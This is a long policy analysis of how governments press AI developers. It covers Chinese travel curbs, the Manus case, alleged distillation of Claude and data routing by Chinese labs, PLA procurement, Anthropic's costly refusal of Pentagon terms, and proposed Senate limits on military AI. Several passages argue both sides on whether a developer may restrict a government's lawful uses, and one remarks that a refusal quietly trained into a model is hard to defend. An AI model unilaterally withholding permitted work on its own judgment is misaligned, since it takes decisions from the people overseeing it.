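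Meetings and spoken instructions are better documented. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). The authorities did not ban these visits. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans, though they didn't necessarily need permission.

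### Who may leave the country

By May 2026, government agencies had begun requiring certain founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval for foreign trips, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but officials were now also selecting people at private firms, based on their importance to the country and not just their rank or employer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

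The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* also reported that top researchers had to hand over their passports to their employers. This is less certain, because the Bloomberg text mentions passports only in connection with state companies and Party officials.

In September, some executives' spouses and children also began to need approval to travel, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). Travel wasn't completely banned, and it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. Officials reportedly planned to extend the restrictions to more people over time.

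The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism translation, 2026) took effect on 15 September. It allows ministries to stop citizens who have broken rules, such as those on exporting technology, from leaving China if the violation may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Article 4 limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. The authorities must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can withhold the explanation if it might affect national security.

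Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, argue that under the rule officials must point to an actual violation and can't ban someone from leaving just because of their job or employer. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore was more worried. He told AFP that China had given itself a "wide remit" and that outsiders would learn how it used that remit only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

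The travel approval system that Bloomberg described covers people because of their work, and it began months before the regulation took effect. Even if Song and Guan are right about the regulation, an engineer who has broken no rule may still need permission for a holiday in Thailand.

### Which chips to use

Beijing has also issued guidance meant to limit AI developers' use of foreign chips, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. They wrote that DeepSeek and Alibaba had committed to using more domestic chips for inference, which means running a finished model. Zhipu was reportedly training models on Huawei's chips.

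The guidance was awkward for developers because Beijing was discouraging purchases that Washington had become more willing to allow. In December 2025, the Trump administration had opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

DeepSeek's and Alibaba's commitments could be a compromise, because training a large model is usually harder to move to new hardware than inference. A developer could serve its customers' requests on Chinese chips and keep its Nvidia chips for training. But the companies also had a commercial reason to switch, since the US government could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips again. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change official pressure caused.

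### How Manus left China and was pulled back

Manus sells an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. It isn't known for training frontier models, but it is the best-documented case of a Chinese AI company trying to move beyond its home government's reach, though its reasons may have been mainly commercial.

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company launched Manus in March 2025, then became a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

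Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus almost immediately. They barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by ThePrint. By early May 2026, they had blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

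Meta gave in anyway, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of the product, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". By September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

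Manus's move to Singapore didn't protect the sale, probably because its founders were still within reach of the Chinese authorities. They lost the buyer but kept their company. The case gave other founders who want to leave China a reason to do so before they build anything valuable there.

New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July and make it harder for companies to leave China later. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) dates their approval to 17 April, during the Manus affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that the rules let the government review overseas investments and asset transfers, order investors to sell their shares, and impose fines, but don't specify which deals would endanger national security. The rules also restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders", as quoted in the Australian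 Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The government could therefore object to a company moving its engineers to Singapore, even if the company never sold shares to foreigners.

### Did users' secrets reach Claude?

The most recent known demand concerns data. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. CyberScoop reported a further allegation that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. The requests allegedly included surveillance footage of a person someone was tracking.

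*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The regulator's staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Officials feared that sensitive military, police and corporate data had reached an American company. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

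According to Anthropic, Alibaba had the largest operation, with more than 151 million exchanges, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. The regulator's choice of targets suggests it cared more about Chinese data leaving the country than about Chinese companies copying an American model.

Two days before Anthropic made its accusation, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies alleged that six Chinese companies were extracting information from American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said this could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked Washington to stop making false accusations.

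The two sets of allegations are only partly consistent. Beijing could have known that companies were copying Claude without knowing that their requests included users' data. But if DeepSeek and Moonshot did send such data to Anthropic, they took a serious risk with their own government's secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state directs everything they do.

### What the army asks for

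The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its requests to suppliers. These are the best public evidence of military interest in Chinese models. McFaul and Bresnick describe several:

| What the PLA wanted | Date | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" | March 2025 | DeepSeek and others |
| Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B |
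| Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | August 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | Not given | DeepSeek |
| Systems for propaganda and "psychological attack" | Not given | DeepSeek |

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools built on DeepSeek. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that pointed to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and the defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

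A request isn't evidence that anyone delivered a working system. Cheung and Lau also found that some PLA experts thought R1 was too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. The police were also trying DeepSeek for surveillance and case files, but mostly used it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

### Use without the developer's help

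None of these requests shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba agreed to help. Both companies publish model weights, so a military unit or its contractor could use a model without asking, as researchers linked to the Chinese military did with Meta's Llama.

The contracts that Cheung and Lau identified went to companies other than DeepSeek, most of them private. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware supplier that uses Huawei's chips and is cleared for classified projects. Such a supplier could install DeepSeek's public weights on its own machines. Procurement notices alone are weak evidence of what DeepSeek has chosen to do, though Cheung and Lau write that it is moving "deeper into the orbit of the Party-state".

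A contract with the developer, a model it had trained on military data, or its engineers working at a base would be better evidence of active cooperation. A classified project could involve all three without appearing on the public platform, so their absence there doesn't rule out cooperation.

Soldiers and police officers may also use a developer's ordinary hosted service. The regulator's fear that their data had reached Claude suggests that some do. The developer's own computers then process their requests, but the company may not know who they are.

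### Why silence proves so little

Most of what outsiders know about the travel limits comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer journalists, but very little can be inferred from that.

A company's silence could mean that it was glad to help the army, that it argued with officials and lost, or that officials never approached it. Article 7 makes it illegal to reveal intelligence secrets, and an executive who complained publicly might find his family barred from travelling. American telephone companies also kept quiet about helping the NSA, though they risked much less by speaking than a Chinese founder would.

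## What does refusal cost, and what makes it possible?

No Chinese frontier developer is known to have openly refused a security demand, so the best evidence on the cost of refusing comes from Anthropic's case. Its Pentagon contract was a small part of its business, but the government's retaliation for its refusal threatened far more revenue. A court blocked much of that retaliation within a month.

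### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so a year of the agreement was worth at most about four days of sales.

Anthropic's executives gave the courts much larger figures for the cost of the retaliation. These come mainly from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters summary of their declarations. The rows overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

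| What was at risk | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement itself | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| All expected public sector sales | More than $500 million a year |
| 2026 revenue, if customers dropped Claude only from Pentagon work | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| 2026 revenue, if many customers avoided Anthropic altogether | Multiple billions of dollars |

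The gap between the last two rows depends on how customers understood the ban. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, expected defence contractors to be the most cautious and estimated that revenue from them could fall by 50% to 100%. He was trying to persuade a judge that the company needed urgent help, so he had reason to stress the worst case.

The losses Anthropic could already identify in March were smaller. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks with financial institutions over about $180 million in business stalled, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut a $10 million contract in half. These losses total roughly $300 million, but most of that was business Anthropic hoped to win or might still recover.

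Rao was as worried about losing investors as he was about losing customers. In a declaration printed in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, he wrote that Anthropic had earned just over $5 billion since it began selling its models but had spent more than $10 billion on training and running them. It therefore relied on outside money. He feared that losing customers would scare off investors, which would leave less to spend on the next model and drive away more customers. One investor told him that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., dropped an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

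Anthropic was lucky in its timing, because it already had its investors' cash when Hegseth made his threat. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that the company had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February. Those investors could still lose money on their shares.

### What happened to the business

The feared collapse did not happen. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, ahead of ChatGPT, according to an article reposted by LightSource. Mathews (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei told staff the public saw Anthropic "as the heroes". Free users bring in little money directly, but some later pay, and a few may choose software for their employers.

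By April, Anthropic's sales were running at $30 billion a year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic earned the Pentagon agreement's yearly maximum in a little over a day. A later funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*.

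The sales figures don't show that refusing brought Anthropic as much revenue as it lost. Programmers were buying Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in large numbers anyway, and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. The figures don't refute Rao's estimate either, because Lin's injunction came 27 days after Trump's order and nobody found out what a full year of the wider ban would have done. They show only that four weeks of that ban, followed by a narrower exclusion, didn't stop a company with a product in such demand from growing.

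The dispute may still be hurting Anthropic. In its October stock market filing, the company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list many possible risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that customers were leaving.

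### A simple model of the choice

A developer should refuse a demand if keeping its limit is worth more than the contract plus the expected cost of retaliation:

V > C + p × R

V is the value of keeping the limit, C is the value of the lost contract, p is the probability that the government retaliates, and R is the additional loss if it does. V can include the financial benefit of other customers' trust and the weight the developer gives to its belief that the use is wrong. It should also include the value of discouraging the next demand.

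For Anthropic, C was at most $200 million. The other two numbers have to be assumed. The table shows a mild and a severe case of retaliation, with costs chosen to match the lower and upper ends of Rao's estimates.

| Assumption | p | R | p × R | Refuse if V is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Severe | 50% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

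Under the severe assumption, the contract makes up less than an eighth of the total cost of refusal, so a threat can be very effective even against a company that hardly needs the government's money. If the developer becomes certain that the government will retaliate, that total rises to $3.2 billion without officials spending anything.

Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told it directly what he would do. Its leaders must therefore have valued the limits very highly, doubted the threat, or expected the courts to reduce the damage. The first explanation has some support in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Anthropic argued that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But it made that argument after refusing, when it had strong reason to sound principled.

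The model leaves out revenue from new customers that a public refusal may attract, which should be subtracted from the cost. It also treats the decision as a single choice, whereas Anthropic bargained for months and gave up most of its other restrictions.

### What a willing rival changes

The Pentagon also had to weigh the cost of losing a developer against the value of removing its limits. Suppose that going without a frontier model on its classified networks would cost the Pentagon $1 billion, and that it values removing a developer's limits at $300 million. If only one developer can do the work, the Pentagon should accept the limits. If a rival offers a similar model on looser terms and switching costs $100 million, the Pentagon should switch, for a net gain of $200 million.

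These figures are invented, but Anthropic's position did change in roughly this way. It was the only developer approved for classified work until xAI joined in February, days before the ultimatum. OpenAI signed on the day the ultimatum expired. Anthropic still had some leverage because the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. That leverage might delay the loss, but it probably wouldn't change the Pentagon's mind.

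A rival can also lower V. If Anthropic cared only about whether the government carried out mass surveillance, its refusal would achieve very little once another company was willing to help. Refusing makes more sense if the developer also objects to taking part itself, or thinks its model is too unreliable for the job, and Anthropic gave both kinds of reason.

Developers would have more leverage if they all kept the same limit, since the Pentagon would then have to accept it, do without their models, or punish the whole industry. But each of them gains business by signing while another holds out, as OpenAI did when Anthropic refused.

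### Customers, owners and courts

Anthropic's other customers were its best protection. Refusing would be much harder for a developer that was counting on government contracts, as the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest said he was. Anthropic is now stronger than it was in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. He also writes that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The $80.7 billion loss in the filing came mostly from an accounting revaluation of notes as the company's shares rose.

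Having many business customers is also a drawback, because a government can frighten them. After the ban, more than 100 companies asked Anthropic what it meant for them. A developer that sold only to consumers would have had fewer customers with federal contracts to lose.

If Anthropic completes its stock market listing, its owners will have limited power to overrule a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and a company of the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated purpose against shareholders' profits. These arrangements make it easier for the leaders to accept a loss on principle, but would protect them just as well if they gave in.

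In the model, the California court reduced R and left C unchanged. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported. A developer that trusts the courts to stop the wider punishment expects to lose less by refusing. If it expects them to halve the severe loss to $1.5 billion, the total in the table falls from $1.7 billion to $950 million. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling raised the expected loss by allowing the government to exclude a supplier over the restrictions in its product.

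### Who came to Anthropic's defence

Thirty-eight employees of rival AI companies also supported Anthropic. In a brief, they told Lin that punishing it would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. They signed as individuals, so the brief doesn't show that their employers agreed.

Trade associations for government contractors complained of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. They had a stake in the case because their members had built Claude into products for the government and might have to rebuild them. They also feared that officials could treat their members the same way.

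Support crossed political lines. The libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, signed the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In Washington, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT used their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) to explain how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect. Defence and AI leaders warned in a statement on the Foundation for American Innovation's website that government contracts now carried "the risk of existential retaliation".

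The briefs probably helped only a little. Lin cited those from the employees and the trade associations when she found that the government's actions would discourage others from speaking, but the government hadn't disputed that point. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion despite the brief from ACLU and CDT. Anthropic's supporters may have helped it more outside court, by making it look less isolated to customers and investors.

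### Why Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Google's employees have tried twice to stop a Pentagon contract. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition, several resigned, and the company let its contract for Project Maven lapse. In April 2026 close to 600 signed a letter against the classified deal, and the number later grew to about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

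Organising had become harder, which is part of the explanation. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs across the industry had made workers more nervous, and managers hoped AI could replace some engineers. Google also said very little about the negotiations. A researcher at its DeepMind laboratory said many colleagues didn't know about the deal, and some hadn't heard of the letter.

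The smaller number of signatures therefore doesn't prove that fewer employees objected, although some may have changed their minds, or those who cared most about the issue may have left.

Google also had much more to lose by giving in to its staff in 2026 than in 2018. Maven was worth around $9 million, and nobody threatened Google for leaving it. By April 2026, Google could point to what had happened to Anthropic and argue that refusing the same terms carried serious legal and business risks. It could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms. The main threat to Google in 2018 came from its own employees, but by 2026 the government probably posed a larger one.

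Protest had more effect at OpenAI. Staff objected to its February deal, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement, and OpenAI added its ban on domestic surveillance within days. The influence of staff can't be separated from that of customers, but OpenAI faced both at once and in public. Google's employees protested two months later, when there was less outside attention and Google had seen the anger at OpenAI pass.

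### Did the pressure spread to other commitments?

On 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had previously promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version no longer committed the company to pausing regardless of what its competitors did. It also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it wanted the whole industry to take, and added regular public reports on risk.

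Anthropic said that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful developers carried on, and that Washington had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety rules. It therefore cited the government's general attitude as part of the background, which is different from giving in to a demand.

The date isn't a strong reason to suspect a closer link, though it is the main one. A revision of this kind probably takes months to write, and the ultimatum came only that day. Lin's detailed account of the meeting and of the emails between Amodei and Michael covers the limits on surveillance and weapons but not the scaling policy. The change also wouldn't have given the Pentagon anything it was asking for, since the policy governs how Anthropic develops and releases models, not what the military does with them.

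An indirect effect is still possible, because a company that expects to lose customers and investors has more reason to worry about falling behind, and so less reason to keep a promise to stop. But Anthropic held to the new position long after its finances had recovered. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow its development of frontier models unless the rest of the industry does too, which fits a concern about competition better than fear of the Pentagon.

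## Who should set the limits on a government's use of AI?

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon, but people disagree about whether a company should decide what its government may do with AI. Some think the decision belongs to elected officials. Others think a company has a right to sell on its own terms, or even a duty to withhold help. Congress has the best claim to decide, since its members answer to voters and its laws bind every supplier and every defence secretary. But by mid-November 2026, Congress had not voted on the main limits that senators had proposed that year.

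### Should elected officials decide?

Hegseth made the government's case in a January 2026 speech, which Hendrix reproduces. He said the Pentagon would use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department" and would reject "ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Trump later accused Anthropic of "selfishness" that put American lives at risk.

There is a serious democratic argument against letting suppliers set these limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. A supplier that can block lawful military acts therefore has a say over war that nobody gave it. Even people who like Anthropic's limits have reason to worry, since another supplier might refuse to help defend Taiwan because it has many customers in China. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view when it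 left the president and the defence secretary to balance such risks.

The argument is much weaker when the executive interprets the law in secret, as it did for the NSA's warrantless surveillance. Voters can't punish a government for a legal opinion they don't know exists. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that he wasn't sure the uses Anthropic refused were lawful. He thinks mass analysis of Americans' data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, although neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed the question. An "all lawful purposes" term leaves that question to the Pentagon's lawyers.

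A defender of the government can reply that some secrecy is unavoidable and that congressional committees can see what the public can't. Lawfare reports that the previous year's defence act gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis. This is a good reason to trust a decision that Congress and the courts can check, but not to let the Pentagon decide alone.

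### May a company sell on its own terms?

The commentator thezvi argues that only the president tells the Pentagon what to do, that Anthropic decides what to do with its own property, and that the Pentagon should go elsewhere if it wants a supplier that follows every order. On this view, Anthropic named two things it would not do itself and never gave the military an order. Thezvi says such restrictions are ordinary in defence contracts.

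This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about a veto when there are several suppliers, because the government can turn to another company's model for a use that one supplier refuses. It works less well when there is only one supplier, as on classified networks before February 2026, because its refusal is close to a veto. The government can avoid this by keeping several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does.

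But a seller's right to choose its terms covers xAI's choice to sell without limits as much as Anthropic's choice to refuse. That right is a reason for the government not to punish a company for refusing, but it doesn't protect Americans whose data the government analyses with a rival's model.

### Does the developer know best?

Amodei argued that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A developer sees its model fail in tests and across millions of ordinary conversations, so it may know about weaknesses that a military buyer would discover only by using it.

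However, a developer knows much less about the battlefield. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the Pentagon's Maven system identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A developer couldn't have learned this by watching people use a chatbot. A developer might also exaggerate a model's faults to avoid a scandal.

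The developer's knowledge is therefore a better argument for a duty to warn the customer than for a veto. The two sides could then settle some disagreements by measuring how well a system performs. A Senate bill described below would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if the system made no more errors than people doing similar work. Maven would not have met that standard on the tank test, where it was wrong 40% of the time and analysts were wrong 16% of the time.

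None of this helps with surveillance, since a more reliable model makes mass surveillance easier.

### AI and the people who could refuse

Amodei argued more broadly in his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI that repressive governments need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and that some of those people refuse. A government with capable enough AI, he said, could do without most of them.

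An agency that wanted to check the messages of a million people, each sending 50 a day, would need 50,000 analysts if each analyst could read 1,000 messages a day. Any of them might object or talk to a journalist. If a model did the reading, a few dozen engineers might be enough. Refusal inside government has changed policy before. In 2004, President Bush changed the NSA's surveillance programme after senior officials prepared to resign. A developer that withholds its model until the law addresses such uses could restore some of the resistance that is lost when a model replaces analysts.

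The law has gaps. Toh pointed out to Hendrix that the military can analyse Americans' data without intending to. Its surveillance of foreign targets picks up Americans' messages, and data brokers sell records that mix Americans' data with other people's. The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, and Toh said it was unclear how much information the two share.

One objection to letting developers set the limits is that it gives private companies unchecked power. When an order needs thousands of people to carry it out, each can judge it separately, whereas a developer makes one decision for every copy of its model. Its leaders might use that power to block abuse, but they might also refuse to help with a lawful tax investigation because they dislike the president.

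Developers can answer that withholding help is a much smaller power than giving orders. The government keeps its staff, its databases and its other suppliers, and Congress can overrule a company by law. That's a good answer today, but it will weaken if governments depend on a few models for most of their work. It's also more convincing when the limits are few, public and written before any dispute, because voters and lawmakers can see them and object. A refusal that a company quietly trained into a model would be much harder to defend.

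If Congress openly authorised the analysis of purchased data and let courts review it, a developer could still decline to sell, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law.

Toh thinks the dispute had already shown the limits of relying on a company to enforce constitutional restrictions on the Pentagon. He wants Congress to write the substantive rules. Rosen similarly argues that contracts can't replace proper governance.

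### What senators proposed

Senate Democrats began drafting limits within days of the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The table summarises the main bills and draws on Just Security's comparison, Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* and the text of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026).

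| Bill and sponsor | Main provisions | Exception or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans AI for launching nuclear weapons, domestic surveillance, and killing without appropriate human judgment | The defence secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Bans most autonomous weapons and most AI profiling of Americans at home | Allows some defensive weapons and responses to specific threats |
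| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Makes a named commander accountable for attacks, requires records and protects whistleblowers | Bans mass surveillance only in some cases |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Commanders must be able to understand a weapon, supervise it and stop it | Human responsibility applies "when appropriate given system design" |
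| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Requires testing and review of autonomous weapons while encouraging the use of AI | Exempts some supervised systems that the secretary considers safer, if Congress doesn't object |

All six sponsors are Democrats. Kelly also introduced a bill with a Republican, Tom Cotton, that would make the Pentagon study how AI affects the skills and judgment of the people who use it.

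Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is unusually precise about surveillance. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to track an American in the United States, link that person's contacts or movements, assign them a risk score, or build a dossier on them. It would prohibit the search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York, which OpenAI's contract only arguably forbids.

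The bill makes exceptions for cyber defence, for people who consent, and for a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's staff or property. A looser exception, at the end of the list of forbidden uses, allows activity that federal law expressly authorises and that has a documented justification. As written, it seems to apply only to selecting people for investigation, but a government lawyer could argue that it applies to the whole list.

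### What the defence bill would change

These ideas have the best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee included limits on military AI in its version, which it approved 18–9 in June, MeriTalk reported. Slotkin told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, that being included in the committee's starting text was a sign of bipartisan agreement.

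The Senate version bans AI from launching nuclear weapons and from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It also bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Just Security notes that the Senate version drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill.

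The weapons ban is less strict than it sounds. Its phrase about human judgment comes from a Pentagon directive that has never clearly defined it, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so copying its words into law wouldn't restore Anthropic's limit, though it would stop a defence secretary from simply rewriting the standard. The bill also adds requirements that the phrase doesn't cover, such as a way for people to stop the system and records of how it chose its targets.

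The committee's text on surveillance is less specific than the other Democratic proposals, which probably leaves government lawyers more room to argue about purchased data. The ban would also apply only to the Pentagon, so the FBI could run the same search. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to protect Americans' personal data in general. She told Hendrix that AI companies opposed to mass surveillance should support this, even though it would undercut how they built their own products.

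The largest gap concerns AI that recommends targets to people. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Grok had contributed to work on Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long each officer had, but Just Security objects that none of the bills makes clear how much time a person needs for their approval to be meaningful. People also make mistakes despite warnings. Recent reporting suggests that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

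Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours military restraint, quotes the critic González, who called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would ban military use of AI. González is right, but the sponsors mostly wanted to regulate such use. The committee's text even urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its own version of the 2027 NDAA in July, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and collect reports of AI failures. The advocacy group ARI complained in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House committee's draft did not strengthen the requirements for human control.

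A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed. MeriTalk reports that Democrats voted against starting the debate, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. Democrats had written most of the bill's AI limits but were holding it up for unrelated reasons.

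The Center for American Progress was still asking for these limits on 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 17 November, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was still urging Congress to pass the bill, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. If the Senate passes its version, negotiators from both chambers will have to agree on a single text, and they could weaken or drop the AI limits.

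### Published terms, audits and a common clause

Congress could also make the Pentagon publish the limits in its AI contracts. Duffy called the Anthropic case "a contractual dispute where no one's seen the contract". OpenAI has already released several paragraphs of its agreement, which suggests that the Pentagon could publish such limits without revealing operations. Voters and lawmakers could then judge the wording, but not how the Pentagon applies it. OpenAI's published ban on surveillance states what "the Department understands" the limit to mean. Brad Carson, a former Army lawyer quoted by thezvi, suspected that a government lawyer could exploit that phrase.

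Independent audits would check how the government uses AI after a contract is signed. A cleared inspector outside the chain of command could read the records of what users asked a model, which Anthropic could not do on classified networks. Gillibrand's bill would help by requiring logs for high-risk uses. The auditor would also need funding, as well as protection from the officials it checks. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee gave much of the testing of autonomous weapons to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

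Putting the same limits in every supplier's contract would stop the Pentagon from replacing a strict developer with a more willing one. Developers can't easily arrange this themselves. thezvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from even consulting Anthropic about terms. Congress can impose the same terms on every supplier. Gillibrand's bill would do this on a small scale, with a clause requiring every frontier supplier to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and dangerous new behaviour within a week.

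Common terms can also remove limits. Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the phrase "any lawful use", and he did so without a vote in Congress.
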